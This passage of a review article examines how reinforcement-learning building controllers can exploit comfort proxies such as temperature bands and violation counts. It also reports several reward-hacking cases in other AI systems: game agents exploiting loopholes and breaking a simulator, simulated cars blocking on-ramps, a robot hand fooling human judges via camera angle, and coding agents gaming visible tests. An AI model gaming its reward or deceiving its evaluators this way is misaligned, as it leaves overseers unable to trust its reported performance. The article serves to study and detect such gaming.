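# Proxy measures of occupant comfort and how learning building controllers exploit them

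## Thermal comfort and the reward a building controller learns from

Heating, ventilation and air conditioning (HVAC) equipment keeps the air in a building warm, cool and fresh enough for the people inside. Buildings use roughly 30 percent of the world's final energy, according to *PIRS*, a paper on reward design for building controllers (Zaregarizi and Yavari, 2026). The software that runs the equipment should therefore keep rooms comfortable and energy costs low, but these goals conflict.

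For decades engineers have written that software as fixed rules, such as holding 21 °C by day and letting the temperature drop at night. Since 2017 researchers have also used deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network tries actions, receives a score, and gradually shifts toward the actions that score well. No sensor measures an occupant's satisfaction, so designers score the controller on a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for comfort, such as a temperature range, a predicted vote, or a count of complaints. In ordinary conditions the proxy and comfort mostly rise and fall together. But a controller trained to maximize its score isn't rewarded for staying within those conditions, and it may score well without making the occupants more comfortable.

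### What a controller can move, and what it can sense

*From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026) uses a four-storey teaching building at the British Columbia Institute of Technology in Canada as its running example. Ten air-handling units control the building's temperatures. One supplies seven zones on the fourth floor (six classrooms and an office area). A zone is a part of a building whose temperature the system measures and controls as one unit. A supply fan and a return fan move the air. Three dampers, which are adjustable flaps in the ducts, control how much used air leaves the building, how much outdoor air enters and how much used air recirculates. The mixed air then passes through a filter and over a cooling coil and a heating coil. An electronic valve regulates the flow of hot water through the heating coil.

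The system runs its fans, dampers and valves to hold target temperatures called setpoints. In one typical schedule from the same review, the heating setpoint is 21 °C from seven in the morning until ten at night and about 15.6 °C the rest of the time. Simple feedback loops open and close the valves until the measured temperature matches the setpoint.

A learning controller may tune this machinery's feedback loops, choose the setpoints and let the existing loops operate the valves, or drive the equipment directly. A controller that only picks setpoints can do little for comfort except change the target temperature, while one that runs fans and dampers can also change how fast the air moves past people and how fresh it is.

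Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues list sensors for temperature, pressure, airflow and velocity, humidity, carbon dioxide, carbon monoxide and the pressure drop across the filters. All of these measure properties of air or equipment. Carbon dioxide is the closest to a measure of people, since they exhale it, but it gives only a rough idea of how many are in the room.

The simplest model of a zone treats it as a single store of heat:

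$$C_z \frac{dT_z}{dt} = \frac{T_o - T_z}{R} + Q_{\text{hvac}} + Q_{\text{int}} + Q_{\text{sol}}$$

Here $T_z$ is the zone's temperature and $T_o$ is the outdoor temperature. $C_z$ is the heat needed to warm the zone by one kelvin, and $R$ is the resistance of the walls and windows to heat passing through them. The $Q$ terms are heat from the equipment, from people and appliances, and from the sun. Suppose $R \times C_z$ is 20 hours, it is 0 °C outside, and the zone is at 21 °C with no sun and nobody in it. Two hours after the heating stops, the zone is still at 19 °C. Because buildings respond slowly, a decision about whether to heat shows up in the temperature hours later. This is a large part of why people use methods that plan over time.

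### A condition of mind and six factors

The usual definition of comfort comes from Standard 55, which ASHRAE, the American society of heating and air-conditioning engineers, first published in 1966 and most recently updated in 2023. The standard defines thermal comfort as the "condition of mind that expresses satisfaction with the thermal environment" and adds that it is assessed subjectively, which means asking occupants. When a survey goes to more than 45 occupants, the standard requires responses from at least 35 percent of them.

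Nobody can survey an office every fifteen minutes, so engineers work from causes. The human body produces heat and has to lose it at the same rate. If it loses heat too fast the person feels cold, and if it cannot lose heat fast enough the person feels hot. Standard 55 names six factors that govern this balance, and four of them belong to the surroundings:

- Air temperature.
- Mean radiant temperature, which is roughly the average temperature of the surfaces around a person. Someone beside a cold window and someone in a patch of sunlight can sit in air of the same temperature and feel quite different.
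- Humidity, since sweat evaporates slowly into damp air.
- Air speed, since moving air carries heat away from the skin.

The remaining two factors are the person's activity and clothing. Activity determines how much heat the body makes, and is measured in mets. One met is 58.2 watts per square metre of skin, about what a person gives off while seated at rest, or about 105 watts for an average adult with 1.8 square metres of skin. Clothing determines how much of that heat the body keeps, and is measured in clo. Trousers, a long-sleeved shirt and a jacket add up to about one clo.

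Thermal comfort is defined as a state of mind. It has six physical causes, and a typical building measures one or two of them. Buildings nearly always measure air temperature and often measure humidity. They seldom measure radiant temperature or the air speed at people's desks, and no ordinary building system measures what people are wearing or how physically active they are.

Researchers who want all six inputs have to assume the ones they can't measure. Zaregarizi and Yavari fix the air speed at 0.1 metres per second and activity at 1.2 met, and assume clothing of 0.5 clo from June to September and 1.0 clo in the other months. Those are reasonable guesses about an average person. It is harder to defend their use of outdoor temperature in the comfort formula, which they chose because their dataset did not provide the indoor air temperature. A well-heated living room on a freezing day is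 then scored as if its air were freezing. They acknowledge that this exaggerates discomfort in summer and winter, and they call the result a proxy. The problem goes beyond exaggeration, because a heat pump cannot change the outdoor temperature, so nothing the controller did could improve the air temperature used in its comfort score.

*Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (2026), a study of an eight-zone home, scores comfort on temperature alone, on the grounds that a richer comfort model needs sensors the testbed lacks.

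### Learning from a reward

In reinforcement learning, the controller acts in steps. At each step it reads some measurements, chooses an action and receives a number, the reward. Its rule for turning measurements into actions is its policy, and training adjusts the policy to make the total of future rewards as large as possible. Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026), in *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, train controllers for a simulated house in Brussels with a heat pump. Every fifteen minutes the controller reads 27 numbers, among them the margins between the room temperature and the limits of what counts as comfortable, the time of day and the weather forecast, and it sets the compressor somewhere between off and full power. What it maximizes is

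$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_k \gamma^k r_k\Big]$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $r_k$ the reward $k$ steps ahead, and $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ the average over the weather and everything else that chance decides. The discount factor $\gamma$ is slightly below one and makes distant rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a step of fifteen minutes, a reward one day ahead counts for about 38 percent of the same reward now.

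Nothing in this procedure informs the controller that the point is to keep people comfortable. As *A Review of Reinforcement Learning Applications* describes the arrangement, feedback on how well the controller has met its targets comes through a reward function that the developer designs. In building control the reward usually has this form:

$$r_t = -\,w_E\,E_t \;-\; w_C\,D_t$$

$E_t$ is the energy the equipment uses during step $t$, or its power or cost. $D_t$ is the discomfort during that step, as measured by the chosen proxy. The weights $w_E$ and $w_C$ set how much each term counts. Both terms are subtracted because both are undesirable, so the highest possible reward is zero, with no energy used and no discomfort recorded. Doubling both weights doubles every policy's total reward but doesn't change the ranking of policies, so only the ratio of the weights matters. The ratio $w_C/w_E$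 is the amount of energy worth using to remove one unit of recorded discomfort.

*Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* has a version with every part filled in:

$$r_t = -\,\omega\,\lambda_E\,P_t \;-\; (1-\omega)\,\lambda_T \sum_{i=1}^{8} c(T_{i,t})$$

$P_t$ is the electrical power of the HVAC equipment and $T_{i,t}$ is the temperature of zone $i$. The function $c$ is zero between 20 °C and 26 °C, and outside that range it equals the number of degrees between the zone's temperature and the nearer limit. If seven zones are at 22 °C and the eighth is at 18.5 °C, the sum of $c$ over the zones is 1.5. The weight $\omega$, between zero and one, sets the relative importance of energy and comfort. The constants $\lambda_E$ and $\lambda_T$ scale the two terms, because power may reach thousands of watts while discomfort reaches only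 a degree or two, and without scaling the energy term would far outweigh the comfort term.

These constants are easy to overlook. *An experimental evaluation of Deep Reinforcement Learning algorithms for HVAC control* (2024) uses nearly the same reward with $\omega = 0.5$ and presents that value as a complete balance between comfort and power. But the balance depends on the $\lambda$s, which determine how many watts count as much as one degree.

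Designers compute $D_t$ from one of three kinds of proxy. With a comfort band, every temperature between a lower and an upper bound counts as comfortable, and the proxy is the time the temperature spends outside the band or the number of degrees by which it is outside. Predicted votes come from the predicted mean vote (PMV), a formula that uses the six factors to predict the average sensation a group of people would report on a scale from -3 (cold) to +3 (hot). *ADAPT* (2026), for example, penalizes the share of people whom a companion formula predicts to be dissatisfied. Occupant feedback is what people do or report, such as complaints, changes to the thermostat, or votes on a phone.

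Details still differ considerably within a family. *Building2Building* (2026), a benchmark of thousands of simulated environments, penalizes the square of each zone's distance from a target temperature instead of using a band, so a two-degree miss is penalized four times as much as a one-degree miss. *Quantifying the Energy Floor* (2026) uses the default reward from the simulator sbsim, which gives comfort a weight of 0.2 and energy cost and carbon emissions 0.4 each. That reward also sets the comfort term to zero whenever the building is unoccupied.

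A review that E. Togashi published in *Energy and Buildings* in December 2025 shows how little agreement there is on reward design. According to Liebeskind and colleagues, the review found 68 reward structures in 79 studies, with weights that the designers chose by trial. Zaregarizi and Yavari cite the same review as showing that most of the rewards suit one problem and rarely transfer to other building types or climates. *Building2Building* likewise calls using one set of weights for thousands of environments "extremely challenging, if not impossible", and it rescales both reward terms for each building type by the performance of a baseline controller, a conventional controller used for comparison with a learned one.

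The count of 68 reward structures depends on how finely they are sorted. A penalty on the squared deviation from a comfort target and a penalty on the deviation itself could count as one structure or two. Coarser sorting would give a smaller number, but there would still be no standard reward. Mendialdua and Garay Martínez likewise write that the field lacks a general reward signal that isn't confined to a specific scenario. When two studies both report that their controller kept people comfortable, they quite likely measured different things.

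### Why the training happens in simulators

Controllers that learn by trial and error need a lot of experience. Liebeskind and colleagues trained each of their controllers for 1.2 million steps of fifteen minutes, or about 34 years of running a house. This took roughly ten minutes on a graphics processor running 128 copies of the simulated house in parallel. They also repeated the training many times to find good settings for the learning algorithm. None of this is possible in a real building, because its operation can't be sped up.

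Learning controllers also perform badly early in training. Zaregarizi and Yavari trained theirs for 50,000 hourly steps, or 5.7 simulated years, and at the end the controllers still ran up electricity costs 11 to 40 percent above those of the rule-based controller they were meant to improve on. The training was deliberately short, but few landlords would allow even that much in a real building. A fair comparison between two controllers also requires the same building and the same weather for both, which is possible in a simulator but not over real winters.

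Most research has therefore stayed in simulation. Shaqour and Hagishima's *Systematic Review on Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Energy Management for Different Building Types* (2022) found that only about 11 percent of the recent work it reviewed considered implementation in a real system. That figure is four years old, but Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in a review of field demonstrations, still contrasted a large body of simulation research with limited use in real buildings.

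Four simulators recur in this literature:

- BOPTEST is an open-source set of detailed virtual buildings which, as Wang, Mahdavi and colleagues (2025), in *An environment-adaptive SAC-based HVAC control of single-zone residential and office buildings*, describe it, scores every controller on the same performance indicators.
- Sinergym is a Python testbed that connects learning algorithms to EnergyPlus, a widely used engine for simulating the physics of buildings.
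- CityLearn models several buildings at once, often with batteries, and serves mainly for research on shifting electricity demand.
- sbsim is the simulator in the Smart Buildings Control Suite, an open-source package on which Goldfeder, Guerra Trigo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Performance of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Control Buildings Efficiently*, benchmarked standard learning algorithms.

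These programs simulate heat, air and electricity. The BOPTEST house in Brussels represents a family of five by the heat their bodies and appliances give off and a timetable that puts them at home before seven in the morning, from eight in the evening and all weekend. Some researchers add simulated occupants who turn a thermostat up or down, but those occupants' preferences are also a formula that someone had to write. If the discomfort term in the reward is wrong, nobody in the simulated house will open a window, fetch a sweater or call the building manager, and the controller will finish its 34 simulated years without any sign of the error.

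## What counts as gaming a comfort measure

A controller games a comfort measure when it raises or maintains its score by means that leave the occupants less comfortable. Gaming is only one of several reasons a controller can finish training with a high score and still leave people uncomfortable. For example, a thermometer beside a warm-air vent reads too high under any controller, which by itself is a measurement error. The controller would be gaming the measure if training led it to favor short bursts of warm air that heat the thermometer but leave the desks cold.

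### When a proxy is hackable

Computer scientists usually call the general problem reward hacking. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. They call a proxy hackable if some change of policy, from $\pi$ to $\pi'$, raises the proxy's return and lowers the true return:

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') > J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi') < J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$$

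$J$ is the expected total of future rewards, computed once with the proxy reward and once with the true one. Such a pair of policies only has to exist among those available to the controller, which may never encounter it during training.

Skalse and colleagues' cleaning-robot example also applies to heating. Suppose a system serves three equally important rooms, and a policy earns one true point for each room it keeps comfortable. If only room A has a thermometer, a policy that heats only A gets a proxy score of 1 and a policy that heats B and C gets 0, although their true scores are 1 and 2. The proxy is therefore hackable. Adding a thermometer in room B fixes this as long as the controller must either heat a room or leave it cold. A policy that leads by at least one point on the proxy can then trail by at most one point in room C, so the higher-scoring policy is never truly worse. If the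 controller can heat a room part of the time, however, heating only A for half the time scores 0.5 on the proxy and heating only C scores 0. Their true scores are 0.5 and 1, so the proxy is hackable again.

Skalse and colleagues proved that if a controller can mix its actions in any proportion, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same score. This is because a policy's return is a sum over all combinations of situation and action, with each combination's reward multiplied by how often it occurs. If two such sums never rank neighbouring policies in opposite orders, they must rise in the same direction, so they rank all policies the same way. The same argument applies even among policies that score close to the best. The proof covers finitely many situations and actions, so applying it to a building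 means dividing temperatures and valve positions into small steps.

No comfort band or predicted vote ranks every policy exactly as the occupants' comfort would. Every comfort proxy in use is therefore hackable, so hackability is a poor way to judge any particular one. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition of hackability is arguably too strict, and that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) adds that hackability doesn't show whether the trained policy does good or harm. For example, the heat pump reward in *Learning to Modulate, Not to Cycle* (2026) charges 1.33 euro cents for each compressor start, to account for wear. A controller can avoid that charge by never running the compressor or by running it continuously. Whether a controller learned the harmless option, running continuously, depended on the learning algorithm.

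Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, proposed a definition of hacking under which fewer proxies count as hackable. A proxy must correlate with the true reward under the behaviour of some base policy, and hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns a lower true reward than the base policy. This reflects how designers choose proxies. Average speed, for example, looks like a good proxy for short commutes because faster traffic means shorter trips in ordinary human driving. But when the researchers trained simulated autonomous cars to maximize average speed, the cars blocked the highway's on-ramps. Traffic on the highway moved freely while the cars behind them on the ramps waited indefinitely, and the penalty for commute time grew to about 25 times its level under the base policy.

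This definition suits buildings well because the baseline controller can serve as the base policy. "Less comfortable" then means less comfortable than under the controller the building would otherwise have. The definition should also require that the proxy score at least match the baseline's, because as written it includes a controller that trained so badly that it does worse than the baseline on both the proxy and actual comfort.

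### Faults in the reward and faults in the training environment

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of learning systems that surprised their makers. It sorts reward hacking into two overlapping categories, one where the reward signal is flawed and one where the training environment allows something it shouldn't. One project, which trained agents to fight battles in the video game StarCraft II, had both problems. The researchers rewarded damage to enemy units, some of which have shields that regenerate, so the agents repeatedly let the shields recover and attacked them again instead of winning. After the researchers closed that loophole, the agents found a way to break the simulator.

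The distinction matters because a flawed reward has to be replaced, while a flawed environment needs a bug fix or an explicit constraint. Dharna and colleagues call the boundary fuzzy because a loophole often depends on both the reward and the environment. For example, a boat in a racing game could score more by circling a lagoon than by finishing the race, only because the game gives points for hitting targets and the targets in the lagoon reappear.

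Ali, Rehman and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Valves*, encountered both kinds of fault while building a controller for the chilled-water valves that cool hotels. They gave no reward bonus for low energy use, because the controller could then earn reward by closing a valve and letting rooms become uncomfortable. The fault in the environment was harder to fix. Their simulator, built from a hotel's records, predicted what would happen next from the seven most similar past moments. In those records, valves were open when rooms were hot because the existing controller had opened them to cool the rooms. For some units, the simulator reproduced that association instead of the valve's cooling effect. On 26 of 45 units, valve opening and energy use moved in opposite directions.

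A controller trained on such units could have learned to open valves because doing so appeared to save energy. In one training run, the reward instead stayed flat for 600,000 steps because the simulated rooms weren't responding to the valve. Ali and colleagues first forced the energy model to respond in the right direction, and later dropped the simulator and trained on recorded data.

### Three failures that look like gaming

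A trade-off that the designer accepted can also leave people less comfortable, since the reward's weights set how much discomfort counts against other goals. In such a trade-off, the discomfort term registers the lost comfort. For example, if a room drifts half a kelvin outside its comfort band, the term records half a kelvin. If occupants are less comfortable but the term hasn't changed, the controller may be gaming the measure.

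The weight on comfort can still be a mistake. At low weights, Liebeskind and colleagues found that the best policy was to leave the house unheated, and the discomfort term recorded the cold in full. If the designer did not foresee that, the controller has hacked the reward as a whole, but the comfort measure is accurate. A further check is to show the designer the resulting temperatures and ask whether the weight should stay. Some cases remain borderline, such as a controller that commits many small violations because each one adds almost nothing to the penalty.

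Whether an action counts as gaming also depends on whose intentions matter. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026), a study of language models, defines an action as gaming if it scores highly and the model's developers or users did not intend it. A chatbot's developers and users often want the same thing. In an office block, the owner pays for the energy and the tenants sit in the cold, so an owner can knowingly accept a trade-off that no tenant would. Calling this gaming would blame the controller for a conflict between the owner and the tenants.

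A controller that learned badly is easier to identify because it also scores poorly on the proxy. The test is to score the learned controller and the baseline controller on the same reward in the same weather. If the baseline scores higher, the learned controller has found no loophole. Comparing it with the best possible policy would be a mistake, because a controller can exploit a loophole imperfectly and score below the maximum.

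Another learning algorithm can also serve as the baseline. In *Designing reinforcement learning algorithms for building HVAC control*, Guo, Ham and colleagues (2025) trained two algorithms on the same reward in the same simulated office. One chose among 48 fixed combinations of fan speed, damper opening and water temperature, while the other could set any value within a range. Over a simulated August, the algorithm with fixed choices used 74 percent more energy. Its relative humidity exceeded 60 percent for 17.4 percent of the time, compared with 6.5 percent for the other algorithm, and its temperature control was also worse. Because it did worse on everything the reward covered, it had failed to learn the task rather than gamed the reward.

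Computing the same proxy from the building's own sensors can show whether a controller games the comfort measure or exploits an error in the simulator. A controller that relied on a simulator error will score well in training and badly in the real building, and the ordinary temperature record will show this without anyone asking the occupants. A controller that games the comfort measure will keep its high score. Dharna and colleagues would reasonably count exploiting a simulator bug as reward hacking, but it isn't a fault in the comfort measure, because the score reveals the problem as soon as the controller runs a real building.

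### A hot day in a Berkeley test room

Guo and colleagues also tested a learned controller on real equipment at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. They set up a 60-square-metre test room as an office with six cubicles. Each cubicle had a heated mannequin in place of a worker, and the team released carbon dioxide to imitate breathing. Between August and October 2023, a rule-based baseline controlled the room for 22 days and the learned controller for 9.

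The learned controller had few choices. During the day it could open the outdoor-air damper to 20 or 100 percent and ask the chiller for water at 6.7 °C or 10 °C, and it decided every fifteen minutes. The baseline always used 20 percent and 6.7 °C. Both had the same setpoint of 22 °C. From six in the morning until ten at night the reward was

$$r_t = -E_t - 2.5\,\big([T_t - 22.5]^+ + [21 - T_t]^+\big)$$

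where $E_t$ is the energy that the chiller, pumps and fan used in the step, in kilowatt-hours, and $T_t$ is the room's temperature in °C. The notation $[x]^+$ means $x$ if it is positive and zero otherwise, so a temperature between 21 °C and 22.5 °C cost nothing. At night only energy counted. A step rarely used more than 0.25 kilowatt-hours, and the researchers chose 2.5 so that one kelvin of violation would cost ten times as much as that.

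On days with an average outdoor temperature below 24 °C, the learned controller saved energy by cooling the room with outdoor air for most of the day and selecting the warmer water, which a chiller produces more efficiently. A regression that adjusted for outdoor temperature estimated the saving at 16.8 percent, based on 7 days of learned control and 21 days of the baseline. The carbon dioxide concentration also fell, although the reward had no term for air quality, which shows that an unrewarded quantity can improve by accident as well as get worse.

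The same strategy failed on a hot day. In the morning the controller used outdoor air and 10 °C water. As the day warmed, 10 °C water could no longer cool the room enough, even with the damper back at its minimum. The controller should have switched to 6.7 °C water but didn't, and after an hour a separate safety rule made the switch.

The controller did not raise its reward by sacrificing comfort to save energy, although the warm room and economical water setting alone might suggest that it did. The discomfort term penalized overheating at 2.5 per kelvin, so a tenth of a kelvin above the limit lowers the reward as much as all the energy the system normally uses in a step. If the room had stayed one kelvin too warm for the whole hour, the discomfort penalty over the four steps would have been 10 points, while the energy penalty for running the equipment at the top of its usual range would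 have been about 1. Colder water would have improved both the imagined occupants' comfort and the controller's reward.

Guo and colleagues aren't certain what caused the behaviour, but they offer three hypotheses. The training data, drawn from four selected days, may have included too little hot weather. The simulator may rarely or never have produced the situation, in which a room that is already too warm returns warmer air to the cooling coil, further raising the demand for cooling. Or the training, which was unstable and gave different results from run to run, may have ended in a poor policy. The second hypothesis is quite plausible because the simulator's typical error in room temperature was 0.54 °C, slightly more than the distance between the setpoint and the upper limit.

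Replaying the hot day's weather in the simulator would help to distinguish a simulator error from a training problem. If the simulated room stays comfortable on 10 °C water, the simulator is wrong. If the room overheats and the controller still keeps the water at 10 °C, the training is at fault.

### Inferring gaming from a second measure

The traffic simulator computes everyone's commute time, so Laidlaw and colleagues could show that their simulated cars had hacked the reward. Buildings have no equivalent calculation of comfort, and the Berkeley room had no occupants. In practice, researchers have to infer gaming from a second measure outside the reward, such as a survey or an extra sensor.

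Software researchers use the same method. *SpecBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that write programs, scores each program on both visible and hidden tests and uses the gap between the scores to measure reward hacking. Weak and strong models both get nearly full marks on the visible tests and differ only on the hidden ones, where even the strongest models score lower than on the visible tests. A building controller could be checked the same way by leaving some thermometers, or a regular occupant survey, out of its reward. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise recommends logging real task metrics separately from the training reward.

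A second measure is also a proxy, so a gap between the two doesn't prove much by itself. If the temperature record is perfect but the survey is full of complaints, the occupants may be annoyed about noise, or the thermometers may always have been in the wrong place. A gap of the same size under the baseline and learned controllers suggests the measure was inaccurate all along, while a gap that widens under the learned controller is evidence of gaming. The absence of a gap is weaker evidence against gaming, because both measures can miss the same problem, as two thermometers will both miss a draught.

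Asking people directly doesn't fully solve the problem either. Dharna and colleagues recount an experiment in which people watched a robot hand on video and judged whether it had grasped an object. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be holding the object.

### Four labels for the evidence

Ali and colleagues tag the claims in their paper as established, measured, simulated or proposed, and readers can see at once which results come from a real hotel. Exploits of comfort measures need similar care, because direct reports are few and much of the case rests on calculation. Each exploit from here on carries one of four labels:

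- **Seen in a real building.** Someone observed the behaviour in operating equipment, and a second measure indicates that comfort suffered. This is the strongest evidence that an exploit matters, and the rarest.
- **Seen in simulation.** A trained controller found the exploit in a simulated building. This shows that learning can reach it, but the harm to comfort is itself the output of a model.
- **Derived from the formula.** The arithmetic of the measure shows that a policy with a better score would leave people worse off. The closed valve in the hotel belongs here. Such a derivation can be certain about the score and still leave open whether any controller would learn the policy.
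- **Known from human practice.** People have gamed the same measure, or one built the same way, without any learning algorithm. Skalse and colleagues cite universities that rejected their best-qualified applicants to look more selective in the rankings. Human cases show that the incentive works on someone who understands the measure, though a controller may lack the actions that a person would use.

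## Temperature bands and counts of violations

A comfort band requires only a thermometer and two limits, so it suits buildings that measure little else. If the lower limit is $L$ and the upper limit is $U$, a zone at temperature $T$ violates the band by

$$v = \max(0,\; L - T,\; T - U)$$

kelvins. This is the same penalty as the function $c$ in the reward for the eight-zone home. Ziadi and colleagues, in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings*, call it a standard choice in learning-based building control. The limits may change with the season or the hour. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues also describe an adaptive band, centred on the temperature that a comfort model predicts people will find neutral.

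Because $v$ is zero everywhere in the band, a controller can vary the temperature within it without penalty. The value of $v$ also describes only a single moment, so someone has to choose how to add up violations over a day or a year, and each method favours different behaviour.

### Adding up violations

The simplest way to total violations is to count them. *Response Surface Methodology coupled with desirability functions for multi-objective optimization* (2024), a study of how to design buildings that don't overheat, counts each hour in which the temperature exceeds the upper limit, however slightly. *CityLearn v2* (2024) defines the CityLearn simulator's comfort indicator as the share of time steps in which the temperature is outside the band.

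Kelvin-hours combine the depth and duration of a violation, so one kelvin outside the band for one hour is one kelvin-hour. *Quantitative Methods for Comparing Different HVAC Control Schemes* (2012) used a total of this kind, averaged over zones. Squaring $v$ before adding gives deep violations more weight. In *User-specified Kelvin-hour budgets within model predictive control for energy-efficient buildings*, Shi and Jones (2026) measure violations in kelvin-hours, but their controller penalizes squared violations when it plans ahead. A designer can also drop the band and add up the distance from a target, such as the band's midpoint.

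Suppose an office is open for ten hours and its comfort band runs from 21 °C to 24 °C. Controller A keeps the room at 20.7 °C, 0.3 K below the band, all day. Controller B lets the room stay at 18 °C, 3 K below the band, for one hour and keeps it at 21 °C for the other nine.

| Measure | A | B | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours outside the band | 10 | 1 | B |
| Share of the day outside | 100% | 10% | B |
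| Kelvin-hours | 3 | 3 | Tie |
| Squared deviation (K²·h) | 0.9 | 9 | A |
| Distance from the 22.5 °C midpoint (K·h) | 18 | 18 | Tie |

Few people could tell 20.7 °C from 21 °C, but at 18 °C most office workers would want a coat. The controller that made people colder therefore scores better on the count of violations. The tie in the last row depends on nine hours that don't affect the other measures. If B had kept the room at 22.5 °C during those hours, its total distance from the midpoint would have been only 4.5.

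Training on these measures would lead to different behaviour. Let $e$ be the reward for the energy saved by running the room one kelvin colder for an hour, and let each unit of penalty subtract $10e$ from the reward.

- With a count, an hour outside the band costs $10e$ at any depth. A controller that leaves the band has no reason to stop at 0.3 K, so it should let the temperature fall for as long as that saves energy.
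- With kelvin-hours, each kelvin outside costs $10e$ and saves $e$. A controller that can hold the temperature exactly will stay inside.
- With squared deviation, being $v$ kelvins outside costs $10ev^2$ and saves $ev$. The best choice is $v = 0.05$ K, so the room sits a twentieth of a kelvin too cold all day. A count would record violations 100 percent of the time, though nobody would notice them.

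These results are derived from the formula, and only the count's leads to a plainly worse room.

A penalty with a ceiling behaves partly like a count of violations. The one Ali and colleagues use for their hotels starts when a room is 0.5 °C off and reaches its maximum at 2 °C, so larger deviations add nothing to it. On a day when the equipment can't bring a room back within 2 °C, the penalty gives the controller no reason to keep the room from getting even hotter. This too is derived from the formula. Guests haven't experienced the effect, because the controller has run only in shadow mode, where the system logs its advice without carrying it out.

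Counts of violations have the well-known weakness of ignoring how large each violation is, and a measure designed to fix this can repeat it. Mulayim, Severnini and Bergés (2024), in *Unmasking the role of remote sensors in comfort, energy, and demand response*, criticize unmet hours for treating minor and significant deviations alike. They propose an index meant to reflect both the size and the frequency of deviations. But the index is the share of time that a room spends within 2 °F (1.1 K) of its setpoint, so a room 3 °F off scores the same as one 10 °F off.

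Some designers also treat temperatures below the band differently from those above it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Control of Space Heating* (2018) penalizes cold slightly more than heat, partly on the basis of the comfort literature and partly because its controller could heat the building but not cool it.

### Why a zone drifts to the cheap edge

In winter, every extra kelvin indoors increases the heat a building loses. In the simple model of a zone as a single store of heat, holding a steady temperature $T$ takes heat at the rate $(T - T_o)/R$, ignoring sun and people. When it is 0 °C outside, holding 21 °C takes 6.7 percent less heat than holding 22.5 °C. With a band from 21 °C to 24 °C, the discomfort penalty is zero at both temperatures, so the reward is higher at 21 °C. In summer, the same reasoning favors the upper limit. This follows from the formula, so any method that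 finds the temperature with the lowest energy use and no penalty will settle at the edge of the band.

Real rooms fluctuate, because people come in, the sun moves and forecasts are wrong. A controller that aims near the edge will therefore spend some time outside. How much is optimal under a linear penalty follows from a short calculation. Let $w$ be the penalty for one kelvin-hour, and suppose the controller can choose the average temperature but can't reduce the fluctuations around it. Lowering the average slightly saves energy in every hour, at the rate $e$ per kelvin. It adds discomfort only in the hours when the room is already below $L$. The best average is the one at which these two effects balance:

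$$P(T < L) = \frac{e}{w}$$

If the penalty for each kelvin-hour below the temperature band is ten times the saving from running the room one kelvin cooler for an hour, the best policy leaves the room too cold 10 percent of the time. A controller that has learned its task perfectly will therefore violate the band many times, mostly by small amounts if the temperature fluctuates only slightly.

People also set conventional controllers to run near the edge of the temperature band. In the simulated Brussels house that Liebeskind and colleagues used, the baseline controller's target is just 0.2 K above the lower limit. A learned controller that does the same in that house is no worse than the one it replaces.

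Keeping a zone at the edge of the temperature band that needs the least heating or cooling isn't always the best strategy. Ziadi and colleagues' most economical controller learned to cool zones ahead of time in summer. A wide band makes this possible because the building can store warmth or coolness for later.

### Many shallow violations, and some deep ones

In *An experimental evaluation of Deep Reinforcement Learning algorithms for HVAC control* (2024), Manjavacas and colleagues documented edge-running, in which a controller keeps temperatures near the limit of the allowed band. They trained three learning algorithms on two simulated buildings in three American climates. One building was a data centre, whose 18 °C to 27 °C band protects computers rather than people. In that building, the TD3 algorithm earned a higher reward than the rule-based controller in all three climates. It used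 much less power, kept the rooms closer to the upper limit and crossed that limit more often.

Under TD3, the temperature never rose as much as 0.7 °C above the upper limit and never fell below the lower one, but the share of time outside the band makes it look as though TD3 sacrificed temperature control to save energy. Manjavacas and colleagues warn that someone who saw only the violation rates could conclude that the data centre had reached critical temperatures. This edge-running occurred in simulation, with no occupants whose comfort could suffer.

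Their other building was a five-zone office. The best of the three algorithms there, soft actor-critic (SAC), let temperatures go up to about 1.6 °C above the band and about 2.4 °C below it. These larger violations occurred because the controller adapted poorly when the band moved from 20–23.5 °C to 23–26 °C in June, usually staying below the new minimum. A room at 20.6 °C, which was within the band in May, was 2.4 °C too cold in June. The rule-based controller also earned a higher reward than all three learned ones, so the office results show poor learning rather than a loophole.

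Later work found cases where a count hides deep violations. Ziadi and colleagues trained two algorithms on the same reward for eight residential zones in Morocco, with a band from 20 °C to 26 °C. At least one zone was outside the band in 37.8 percent of time steps under SAC, compared with 15.4 percent under the other algorithm, PPO, and 46.6 percent under the rule-based controller. SAC also used 27.6 percent less energy than the rule-based controller, so it appears to win on both comfort and energy. (The rule-based controller relaxes its setpoints to 18 °C and 27 °C when it treats a zone as unoccupied, so some of its violations may be deliberate.)

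Measured in kelvin-hours, the results look worse. The median zone accumulated 4,513 kelvin-hours over the year under SAC and 615 under PPO, and SAC's worst zone reached 10,713. That zone was outside the band for at most 37.8 percent of the year, or about 3,300 hours, so its violations averaged at least 3.2 K. Ziadi and colleagues attribute this to the zone's many occupants, whose body heat raised the temperature faster than the controller anticipated. The reward penalized every kelvin of violation, so the controller did not exploit the comfort term. But anyone choosing between the controllers by violation rate would have missed how hot that zone became.

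### Whether the edge is comfortable enough

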